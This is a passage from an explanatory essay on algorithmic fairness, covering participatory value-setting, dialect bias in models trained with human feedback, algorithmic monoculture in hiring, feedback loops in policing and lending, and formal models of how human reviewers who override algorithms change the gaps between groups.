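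The setting also favoured the method. The demonstrations came from a program that lost 1,000 points for eating a ghost and made 3% of its moves at random to imitate human error. The algorithm that inferred the values used only four features, including the number of ghosts eaten. An employer using this method would have to rely on past managers' decisions as demonstrations, and those decisions can carry the same prejudice as biased labels.

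### Public judgement

One teacher's examples reflect only that teacher's views. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, argues that a human in the loop is enough when everyone shares the goal, as when a pilot supervises an autopilot. When a system affects many people with competing interests, he would add a social contract, in which society decides which values take priority and who bears the burdens. With driverless cars, for example, society would have to decide how much risk to pedestrians is acceptable to protect passengers. Rahwan lists several ways to find out what people want, including voting rules and large surveys. His team had collected over 30 million decisions about driverless-car dilemmas.

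A much smaller project took the idea as far as a working algorithm. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. Its dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Researchers used a framework called WeBuildAI to let donors, recipient organisations, volunteers and staff design a fairer method:

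1. Participants chose between pairs of possible recipients that differed in travel time, poverty rate, size and so on. A program learned a model of each person's priorities from the answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rules.
2. The 15 people who completed every session picked the model that better matched their beliefs. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.
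3. For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. The Borda rule combines the rankings, giving an option no points for last place, one for second to last, and so on upwards.
4. A dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with reasons, and makes the final choice.

Nearly all participants wanted to keep the dispatcher, who might know things the algorithm does not. The way the researchers asked affected some answers. One staff member's written rules favoured poorer areas, but her choices between pairs put more weight on short trips. She kept the model based on her choices because it was closer to how the work is done.

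The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations:

| | Dispatchers' decisions | WeBuildAI |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

More donations went to poorer areas, and trips did not get longer. Choosing recipients at random would have spread donations even more equally (a Gini index of 32), but would not have favoured poorer areas. These figures come from a simulation in which no dispatcher overrode the algorithm, and the comparison did not cover race or sex. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects* page, researchers there are working on scaling up the framework.

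Participants also decided how much each group's opinion should count, and all but one thought the groups should have unequal influence. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Since there were only three staff members and eight recipient organisations, each staff member's model counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's. The people who eat the food had no vote, because the researchers had no contact details for them and thought these people knew too little about how the service worked. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead.

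Even when votes have equal weight, the result can depend on how they are counted. Suppose six models rank three charities X, Y, Z and four rank them Y, Z, X. Under the Borda rule, which here gives two points for first place and one for second, Y wins with 14 points to X's 12, although six of the ten models prefer X to Y. If Z drops out, X wins by six to four. A defender of the rule can argue that Y is a reasonable compromise because no model ranks it last. A critic can reply that removing a charity that was never going to win shouldn't change the winner.

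A vote can also go against the people an ethical constraint is meant to protect, because if most participants are content with a rule that disadvantages a minority, an accurate count will reproduce that rule. WeBuildAI suggests limiting participants' control to what can be justified by principles everyone could accept, but then someone has to identify those principles.

Supporters of participation argue that leaving people out is worse. Data & Society (2023) describes people who struggled to get benefits they needed through online systems designed with users like the designers in mind. Testing with a wider range of users could have prevented this. However, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that participatory projects differ widely and lack shared principles or accountability. An organisation that picks the participants, the questions and the weights can steer the outcome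 while presenting it as public judgement.

Rahwan accepts much of the journalist Walter Lippmann's old argument that the public knows too little to make policy, but replies that experts cannot decide by themselves what a society should value. That suggests a division of labour in which the public helps to choose the aims and experts work out how to meet them. The food project partly fits this pattern, since participants set the priorities and researchers did the mathematics. But the researchers also chose which factors participants could weigh, based on earlier interviews.

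### Written principles and human feedback

Chatbots answer too many kinds of question for anyone to write a rule for each, so developers often train them on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

Constitutional training, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces some of these human comparisons with written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and rewrites it, and the developers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model, instead of human raters, then judges which of two answers fits the principles better. Outsiders can read published principles and object to them, which they can't easily do with thousands of raters' private preferences. But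 the developers still choose the principles, and a model determines how they apply to each case.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, 2026). It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of how it affects the models' behaviour.

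In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues found that language models associated more negative traits with writers of African American English than with writers of Standard American English, even when the texts had the same meaning. When the researchers mentioned race openly, the models were comparatively positive about African Americans. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), this gap between open and hidden prejudice was especially wide in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

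One likely reason is that a rater can spot an openly racist sentence in a single answer, while a slightly worse opinion of people who write in one dialect shows up only when someone compares many pairs of answers. The reward model may also add its own bias. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models were biased against African American Language, another name for the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* puts the average loss of accuracy on such texts at 4%.

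A newer test only partly agrees with Hofmann and colleagues. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, laziness and politeness. The tweets came in 2,019 pairs with the same intent, one in each dialect. The models again tended to rate the African American English tweets worse. But naming each tweet's dialect widened the gap, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found less prejudice when race was explicit. This may be because the newer test named the dialect and not the writer's race, and training may have reduced the prejudice models show when race is named but not when a dialect is. All three models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones.

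The gap was also much larger when a model saw both tweets side by side than when it rated them separately. Employers may use a model to rank job candidates against each other, so a developer who tests one application at a time could underestimate the bias in the shortlist.

Kondapally and colleagues then tried to correct the models with a more direct constraint. They trained each model to give the same score to a Standard American English tweet and its counterpart, using its original score for the Standard American English tweet as the target. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it compared them side by side. The method also treats the model's rating of Standard American English as correct for both dialects, which is a judgement about whose language sets the standard.

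## How decisions that are best one at a time can do harm in total

The ethical constraints described so far each apply to a single system. A system can meet its constraint and make the best available choice in every case, while the decisions together still do harm. This can happen in three ways:

- Across decision-makers: many employers rely on the same algorithm, so its mistakes fall on the same applicants everywhere.
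- Across time: today's decisions change the people or the data that later decisions depend on.
- Across components: several steps that are each fair combine into an unfair process.

### Two firms and one shared ranking

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a region that grows a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a shock, and even when the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

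In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but unknown to them. Each firm gets its ranking from either its own human evaluator, who judges independently of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

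Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0, and the probability of a ranking is proportional to q^d, where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order. (Statisticians call this the Mallows model.) A lower q means a more accurate ranking. Let q be 0.5 for people and 0.46 for the algorithm, so that people put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. A firm can then expect to hire someone worth:

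| | If it hires first | If it hires second | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use the algorithm | 7.36 | 5.00 | 6.18 |
| Both firms use people | 7.14 | 5.27 | 6.21 |
| It alone uses the algorithm | 7.36 | 5.41 | 6.38 |
| It alone uses people | 7.14 | 5.15 | 6.14 |

If the rival uses people, a firm does better with the algorithm (6.38 against 6.21). If the rival uses the algorithm, the firm still does better using it too (6.18 against 6.14). The algorithm is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the other firm does. But when both firms adopt it, each gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 each would get if both used people.

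The firm that hires second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm's ranking, the second firm gets the candidate ranked second, who is worth 5.00 on average, no more than a candidate picked at random from the three, whereas its own evaluator would judge the two remaining candidates afresh. As a result, the best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% when both use people.

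Kleinberg and Raghavan's Theorem 1 says when this can happen. It needs two conditions:

- Preference for the first position: when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate in first place on either list is worth more on average than the candidate in second place on that list. This means that the firm hiring second does better with an independent ranking than with a copy of its rival's.
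- Preference for weaker competition: the firm hiring second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, because better candidates are left.

If both hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would do better if both used people. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Start with an algorithm exactly as accurate as people. A firm whose rival uses it prefers people, by the first condition.
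2. Improve the algorithm gradually. A nearly perfect algorithm is worth using even if the rival has it too, so somewhere on the way the firm becomes indifferent. In the example this happens at a q of about 0.468.
3. At that point, sharing the algorithm is worth exactly as much to a firm as using people against a rival with the algorithm. By the second condition, that is less than it would get from using people against a rival who also uses people.
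4. Improve the algorithm a tiny bit more. Both firms now strictly prefer it, and the loss is still there.

In the example, the trap exists only when the algorithm's q is between about 0.450 and 0.468. If the algorithm is more accurate than that, firms do better sharing it than using people. If it is less accurate, a firm whose rival had the algorithm would keep its own evaluator.

The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every plausible model of error. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills a ranking one place at a time by weighted random draws, an independent ranking has no advantage over an equally accurate shared one, and monoculture does no harm. The theorem shows that the harm is possible but doesn't establish how common it is.

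### How large the loss can be

In the example, the firms lose only about 0.5% of what they would get if both used people. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention another case, with normally distributed errors, where the loss is about 4%. The firms' combined total is highest, at 12.53, when one uses the algorithm and the other uses people. When both use the algorithm, the total is 12.36, or 1.4% less.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the price of anarchy is at most 2, for any number of firms and any number of shared or private rankings. The price of anarchy is the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is an outcome from which no firm would gain by switching on its own.

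The argument compares an equilibrium with the best arrangement by dividing the people hired in the best arrangement into two groups. In the equilibrium, firms with earlier turns have already hired the first group, so their value counts towards the equilibrium total. The second group is still available, so the firm that would have hired them could get at least their value by switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so this firm must already be getting at least that much. One of the two groups accounts for at least half of the best total, so the equilibrium total is at least half that total too.

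A factor of 2 is still a large loss, and the bound is tight. Suppose a huge pool has only two good candidates, one slightly better than the other. One shared ranking always puts the best person first and everyone else in random order. Another puts both good candidates near the top but doesn't distinguish them from the weaker candidates around them. If every firm used the second ranking, the firms would together hire both good candidates. But each firm prefers the first ranking because, if it gets to choose first, it will hire the best person. All the firms therefore use the first ranking, and the other good candidate almost always goes unhired.

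The bound depends on a condition called stochastic consistency. For any two candidates, whatever the rest of the ranking looks like, the correct order must be at least as likely as the reverse. Random error usually satisfies this, but prejudice may not. If a ranking is more likely than not to put a weaker man above a stronger woman, it breaks the condition. When the correct order is only guaranteed to be at least (1 − δ) times as likely as the reverse, the bound becomes

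1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

This is about 2.6 when δ = 0.2 and 5 when δ = 0.5. If the bias has no limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. The reassuring result is therefore weakest where discrimination is the concern. It also measures only the total value of the people hired, not who is left out.

### Applicants rejected everywhere

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of good applicants are rejected by all three. If they share an algorithm, all three may reject the same 20%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues call this pattern outcome homogenisation in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. If all three employers reject the same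 20%, the ratio is 20 / 0.8 = 25. A ratio of 1 would mean no more overlap than chance.

They trained sets of simple models on credit and census data. The ratio generally rose when the models in a set learned from the same examples instead of separate samples from the same source, while error rates hardly changed. The overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so a check on group averages could miss it. Building on a shared pre-trained model had mixed effects. In one test on photographs, models trained from scratch failed on the same images more often than models built on a shared pre-trained model.

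Toups, Bommasani and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial systems for speech, facial expressions and text (*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, 2023). On one set of recordings, three speech systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%. Improving one system didn't necessarily reduce these shared failures. When Amazon's text system improved between 2020 and 2021, it corrected its errors on 78 texts that all three text systems had got wrong, but made new errors on 78 others that the other two also got wrong.

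People can also fail on the same cases as each other. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two models on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results overlapped even more than the models' did. But the models' results overlapped most for dark skin, while the overlap between the dermatologists did not differ significantly by skin tone.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) was the first large study of real applicants. It used records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all customers of the vendor pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position then recommended them or not. On average, the models did not recommend about 42% of applicants, and employers usually rejected those applicants.

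Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations. If each position had independently turned away 42% of its applicants, only about one in 6,000 would have got none. This benchmark is crude, because positions differ and people who apply ten times may not be typical. The rejections overlapped partly because 42 of the models served more than one company, and partly because pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so a single bad session could affect many applications.

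To check whether these applicants were unsuited to the jobs they chose, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues ran every applicant through every model. They found that each would have got at least one recommendation somewhere. But applicants would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. The number of applicants whom every firm rejected was almost exactly what we would expect if the firms decided independently. This comparison is the best evidence that algorithmic screening differs from what came before, but it is not quite fair because the applicants in the experiment were fictitious. They may have differed less in ability than real applicants, which would make firms less likely to agree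 about them.

### Language models that agree

Employers that use different language models may still get similar judgments. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

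*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models from ten developers in simulated hiring. Each prompt described a vacancy and two candidates, and the model chose one to invite for an interview. The researchers made eight versions of one candidate, changing only the name and graduation date to suggest race, sex and age. They also compared each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a system that only continues text into a useful assistant.

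All ten models rejected the same candidate 5.6% of the time before post-training and 17.3% of the time afterwards. Some of this increase probably comes from good judgement. Ten perfect judges would always reject the weaker of two candidates, and post-training did make the models respond more to skills and qualifications.

The differences between groups are harder to justify, because the candidates were otherwise identical. After post-training, the share of candidates rejected by all ten models ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age. Age accounted for most of the difference. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after post-training. An employer that tested only its own model might find a small age bias without knowing that most of its competitors' models had it too.

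These models were fairly small and freely available, and employers may use stronger ones. If more accurate models do make more similar errors, stronger models could agree with each other even more.

### Whether monoculture really excludes more people

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), the latter also a co-author of the hiring theorem, doubt that any of this shows monoculture to be more exclusionary. They mainly argue that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how many algorithms employers use. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without work either way. A candidate rejected by one firm may also still be hired by another using the same algorithm, because the runner-up at the first may be the best candidate left when the second hires.

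A similar argument applies to groups. A shared algorithm that ranks all members of a group at the bottom will certainly shut them out of jobs, while separate algorithms might not. But separate algorithms can also leave a person jobless even if none of them ranks that person low. For example, a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second gets no job if each algorithm ranks a different person first. So which system is riskier for a group depends on how biased the algorithms are, though a single algorithm is easier to audit.

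This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture causes unemployment, but it is less convincing for screening. Hedden and Raghavan assume that firms rank everybody and work down the list until they fill their posts. A fixed cut-off like the one in the pymetrics data rejects the same person whether or not the stronger candidates have already found jobs. Hedden and Raghavan answer that passing a screen is of little use unless it changes who gets hired. That is fair, but people who never pass a screen can't be hired.

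They also doubt that the same people would lose year after year, since a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and experience. That depends on the design, because an algorithm that reuses game results for 330 days won't account for a degree the applicant has since finished.

A freight simulation supports part of their case. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), language models chose hauliers for fifty companies. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to the same haulier. Its capacity then ran out and its prices rose, so later requests spread more widely. Splitting the companies between models from three developers had no clear effect on the concentration, but showing each haulier's remaining capacity cut it by a third. Job candidates can't work for every employer either, so some employers must turn from the favourites to other candidates.

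### Decisions that shape later data

Police forces have used software that predicts crime from past records and sends patrols accordingly. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the records show 60 offences in district A and 40 in district B. The software sends 60% of patrols to A and 40% to B. A patrol is equally likely to find an offence in either district, so on average 60% of the new records come from A. The new records repeat the original imbalance and so seem to confirm it.

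A small real difference between A and B makes this worse. Suppose patrols find an offence on 50% of days in A and 45% in B. Splitting patrols about 53 to 47 would match these rates. But each new record from A sends more patrols there, which produce more records, and in the long run almost all patrols go to A. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) found that crimes reported by residents, who report them whether or not a patrol is nearby, reduce this effect but do not remove it.

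Their remedy is to give less weight to crimes that patrols discover in heavily patrolled districts. In the example with equal crime, each offence found in A could count as 1/0.6 = 1.67 and each one in B as 1/0.4 = 2.5. Both districts would then add the same amount to the record on average, and the split would move towards 50 to 50.

The missing data on rejected applicants cause a similar problem in lending and hiring. Hedden and Raghavan consider a version of this problem perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. If a shared algorithm initially gives a good candidate a low score, employers may never collect the evidence that would correct it. In their simulations of repeated hiring, firms that started with separate information made better choices over time than firms that all started with the same information. A single algorithm that pooled the separate firms' information did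 better still, but competing firms might not be willing to share theirs.

### Loans that change later credit scores

Decisions can also change the people they are about. Liu and colleagues (2018) studied a hypothetical lender whose decisions affect borrowers' future credit scores. According to Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks, in *Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice*, the study found that a constraint meant to help a disadvantaged group could raise, lower or not change its scores after just one round of lending.

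In the earlier loan example, 40 of 100 applicants in group B would repay, and the bank can tell who they are. Suppose that repaying a loan adds 50 points to a person's credit score and defaulting takes away 100.

| Loans in group B | Repaid | Defaulted | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (no constraint) | 40 | 0 | +20 |
| 50 (gap capped at 10 points) | 40 | 10 | +10 |
| 60 (same rate as group A) | 40 | 20 | 0 |
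| 70 (if group A's rate were 70%) | 40 | 30 | −10 |

With equal approval rates, the group gains nothing on average, and the twenty people who default will find it harder to borrow next time.

At a more cautious bank, the same kind of constraint could help. Suppose a bank lends only to people whose estimated chance of repayment is at least 75%. With these score changes, borrowers gain on average whenever their chance is above two-thirds. A constraint that brought in people with a 70% chance would raise their scores by an average of 5 points each. Whether the constraint does good therefore depends on who receives the extra loans and on how scores respond. The bank may not be able to learn how scores respond from its past data. Credit scores also aren't all that matters to borrowers, since a loan may have paid for something they needed.

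Comparing employers by their hiring rates can also mislead, because applicants change where they apply over time. Fazelpour and colleagues describe a simulation by Dai, Fazelpour and Lipton in which only some employers aim for equal hiring rates. Applicants from the disadvantaged group learn where their chances are better and apply there. In the end, the two kinds of employer can look equally fair by their own hiring rates, although one kind hires far more people from that group. The workforce also becomes more segregated.

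### Fair parts and an unfair whole

A hiring process usually has several steps, and small disparities multiply across them. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, a model passes 42 women and 50 men, and a manager then invites 28 of those women (67%) and 40 of those men (80%). The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.84 for the model and 0.83 for the manager. Both steps pass the four-fifths rule, but the whole process has a ratio of 0.70 and fails it.

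A process can produce unequal results for two groups even if each of its parts treats them exactly equally. Suppose two tests each pass 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The men who pass one test are mostly the same men who pass the other, while women's results on the two tests are unrelated, so more men than women pass both.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pass test 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Pass test 2 | 50 | 50 |
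| Pass both | 25 | 40 |
| Pass at least one | 75 | 60 |

The employer puts women at a disadvantage by requiring a pass on both tests, and men at a disadvantage by requiring only one. Checking each test alone could not reveal these disparities, because they come from how the results overlap.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) studied such problems in *Fairness Under Composition*, mainly using a different standard of fairness, under which people who are similar for the purpose of a task should have similar chances. Combining decisions can violate this standard too. Suppose two similar people apply to ten colleges that decide independently, and each college accepts one of them with probability 10% and the other with probability 5%. The gap at each college is only 5 percentage points, but the first person has a 65% chance of at least one offer and the second has a 40% chance.

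They also considered tasks that compete with each other. An employer might bid the same amount to show a job advertisement to every qualified person, while a shop bids more to show baby clothes to new mothers. Each policy is reasonable on its own. But if a web page has only one advertising space, the shop outbids the employer for it, and new mothers see the job advertisement less often than equally qualified men.

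A total can also look fair when some of its parts are not. In the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants overall, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani, Bana and colleagues checked each position separately, they found an adverse impact on Black applicants in about 11% of positions, which received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. These differences remained even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model.

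### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer who checks one case at a time can notice that a model has misread a CV or ignored a relevant qualification. Correcting the mistake gives that applicant a chance at this employer, whatever the others decide. But the reviewer usually can't tell whether the same model has rejected the applicant at nine other firms. Toups and colleagues point out that individual decision-makers often can't observe each other's decisions, and that nobody in particular is responsible for people whom every system fails.

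An individual file also does not show how the data came about. An officer reviewing a patrol plan correctly sees that district A has more recorded crime, and has no reason in that day's figures to change the plan. A loan officer who approves a risky application to meet a target may not learn for years whether the loan helped the borrower. The manager in the two-step example sees only the 42 women and 50 men who passed the model. Someone who monitors aggregate outcomes has to multiply the two steps' ratios to find their combined effect. Public participation in setting the constraints might help decide which totals matter, but it would not show those totals to the reviewer.

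A reviewer can still reduce the harm without seeing it. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, people are useful because their mistakes differ from the algorithm's and from each other's. Reviewers at ten firms who each form their own opinion may accept different applicants from among those the algorithm rejected. They lose this advantage if they simply accept the algorithm's recommendation, share the same prejudices, or never see the applications it rejected.

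## What formal models predict when a person can override an algorithm

A reviewer can change an algorithm's decisions in two ways, by reversing an approval or by reversing a rejection. Let r be the share of a group that the algorithm approves, d the share of those approvals that the reviewer reverses, and u the share of the algorithm's rejections that the reviewer reverses. The group's final selection rate is

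r(1 − d) + (1 − r)u

The first term is the algorithm's approvals that the reviewer keeps, and the second is the rejections that the reviewer reverses. The expression equals u + r(1 − d − u). If d and u are the same for two groups, the leading u cancels when we subtract one group's rate from the other's, so the final gap is the algorithm's gap multiplied by (1 − d − u).

### Random overrides

Suppose the algorithm approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the reviewer reverses one decision in ten at random, so that d = u = 0.1.

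Group A: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58
Group B: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

The gap falls from 20 points to 16 even though the reviewer hasn't read any of the files, so a smaller gap after review doesn't prove that anyone found and corrected a bias.

Random overriding is also an expensive way to narrow a gap. In the earlier loan example, the bank knew exactly who would repay and earned 100 units. Random reversals would make it refuse ten people who would repay and lend to ten who would default, cutting its profit to 80 units. A constraint that capped the gap at the same 16 points would cost the bank only 4 units.

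A manager who sees only the shortlist can remove people but can't add any, so u = 0. If the manager removes 10% of the shortlisted people in each group (d = 0.1), the selection rates fall from 60% and 40% to 54% and 36%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 18, but the ratio of the rates stays at 0.67, so whether this review seems to help depends on the measure.

The number of overrides reveals little either. Suppose a reviewer changes ten decisions in each group of 100:

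| Decisions the reviewer reverses | Final rate, A | Final rate, B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at random in each group | 58% | 42% | 16 |
| Ten approvals in A, ten rejections in B | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Ten rejections in A, ten approvals in B | 70% | 30% | 40 |

Real reviewers may do worse than chance at finding mistakes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

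### Following a fair algorithm for one group only

A person can also widen the gap between two groups by sometimes following an algorithm that approves both groups at the same rate. Suppose a person working alone approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B. One algorithm would approve 70% of both groups, and another 55% of both.

| The person follows the algorithm for | Result with the 70% algorithm | Result with the 55% algorithm |
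|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 60% and 50% | 60% and 50% |
| Both groups | 70% and 70% | 55% and 55% |
| Group A only | 70% and 50% | 55% and 50% |
| Group B only | 60% and 70% | 60% and 55% |

If the person follows the 70% algorithm only for group A, the gap doubles from 10 points to 20. Group B's approval rate doesn't change, so group B is worse off only relative to group A, unless places are limited and the extra approvals in group A use them up. With the 55% algorithm, the gap can't widen, whichever group the person follows it for.

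*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that asking people to look harder at doubtful cases can leave protected groups worse off than the algorithm alone would, if the overrides correlate with group membership.

### Fairness that survives selective compliance

Designers rarely know in advance when people will follow their algorithm. In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) therefore looked for "compliance-robustly fair" algorithms, which cannot make the gap between groups wider than if the person had decided alone, whichever recommendations the person follows. They chose this baseline because no algorithm can help if a biased person ignores all its advice. They published a shorter version in 2024 as *Rethinking Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*.

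Their main measure is the gap in approval rates among people who deserve approval, such as applicants who would repay, though they show that the problem also arises for equal selection rates. They prove that an algorithm is compliance-robustly fair exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Its own gap is no larger than the person's.
- In the group that the person treats worse, it is at least as generous as the person to every type of applicant (a type is a combination of features, such as education and past defaults).
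- In the group that the person favours, it is at most as generous as the person to every type.

Under the last two conditions, following the algorithm can only raise the disadvantaged group's rate and lower the favoured group's, so the gap cannot widen in its original direction. The first condition rules out a wider gap in the opposite direction. All three conditions are necessary. For example, if the algorithm is harsher than the person on even one type of applicant in the disadvantaged group, the person will widen the gap by following it only for that type. The proof also covers people who average the algorithm's advice with their own opinion.

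The 70% algorithm fails the third condition because it is more generous to group A than the person is. This condition can conflict with accuracy. If 70% is the most accurate rate for both groups, a compliance-robust algorithm still can't recommend more than 60% for group A, so it has to repeat the person's mistake there. It could recommend 60% for both groups, which would be equal and more accurate than the person's decisions. Recommending 60% for A and 70% for B would be just as robust and even more accurate, but its rates would differ by 10 points.

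In some cases, no algorithm can be robust, equal and at least as accurate as the person. Ge and colleagues prove this with two very different groups. Suppose 90% of group A and 10% of group B would repay, and the bank knows nothing else about the applicants. A loan officer estimates the groups' chances at 90% and 5%, which gives an average squared error of 0.091. An algorithm that corrects the 5% to 10% is robust and slightly more accurate, but leaves a gap of 80 points between the groups. An algorithm that treats the groups equally has to give everyone the same estimate, and the best such estimate, 50%, has an error of 0.25.

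The paper concludes that it may be better to drop the requirement that the algorithm be fair by itself. The example is extreme and proves only that the conflict can happen. An algorithm with all three properties does exist if the most accurate policy already treats the groups equally, and the person is biased and makes at least one mistake that robust advice can correct.

Ge and colleagues also ran a simulation with sentencing records from Virginia, which in 2002 introduced a tool to help judges identify low-risk offenders. They estimated how 170 judges had sentenced without the tool and when each judge later followed it. They then replaced the tool's advice with that of other algorithms. With the most accurate algorithm, racial disparity grew for 54% of judges. With an algorithm that was fair by itself, disparity still grew for 14% of judges, and 27% became less accurate. With the compliance-robust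 algorithm, disparity grew slightly, and for only two judges.

The simulation assumes that judges would follow the new advice in the same pattern as the old. The guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption, but it does require a good estimate of how each judge decides alone. The robust algorithm also uses race and differs from judge to judge, so two defendants who differ only in race could get different recommendations, which a court might well call disparate treatment.

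### Overrides without prejudice

Reviewers can treat groups differently even if they care only about accuracy. Morgan and Pass (2017) proved in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making* that an algorithm with equal error rates across groups can lead a rational person to discriminate, unless the groups have nearly equal base rates or the data predict everyone's outcome perfectly.

In the earlier loan example, 60 applicants in group A and 40 in group B would repay. Suppose that in both groups the algorithm recommends 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

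| | Recommended, would repay | Recommended, would default | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 48 | 8 | 86% |
| Group B | 32 | 12 | 73% |

A loan officer who requires a 75% chance of repayment and knows each applicant's group will accept every recommendation in group A and override every one in group B. The officer holds no false belief about group B, but the 32 people in it who would have repaid get no loan because of their group.

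Designers often hide the protected attribute from an algorithm to prevent discrimination. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* that this can fail when the person using the prediction has false beliefs about the groups. Suppose group A scores 2 points higher than group B on average, but the reviewer believes the difference is 10. A prediction that ignores group membership can correct the reviewer's belief about the overall average but not about the difference, which stays at 10 points. Separate predictions for each group do correct the believed difference. If the reviewer gives the data three-quarters of the weight, the difference in the final estimates falls to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 points. Without a reviewer, hiding group membership gives the smaller difference, 0 points compared with 2 for separate predictions.

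In a preliminary experiment, 1,241 people guessed how others had done on a maths test. They saw each test-taker's gender, age and education, and an average score for comparison. Women had done better than men. The guesses favoured men when the average combined both sexes, but the difference disappeared when the average was separate for each sex.

The participants' mistake differed somewhat from the one in the model, though, because they misjudged how education relates to scores for each sex. When they saw the combined average, they rated women and men of the same age and education about equally, and seeing separate averages led them to rate women higher. The model also assumes that reviewers want to be accurate and that data can change their minds, so it offers no remedy for a reviewer who simply dislikes a group.

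Even a successful partnership between a person and an algorithm may not benefit everyone. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives an example, with results reported as average errors, in which a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5.

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor with algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
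| Patient type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

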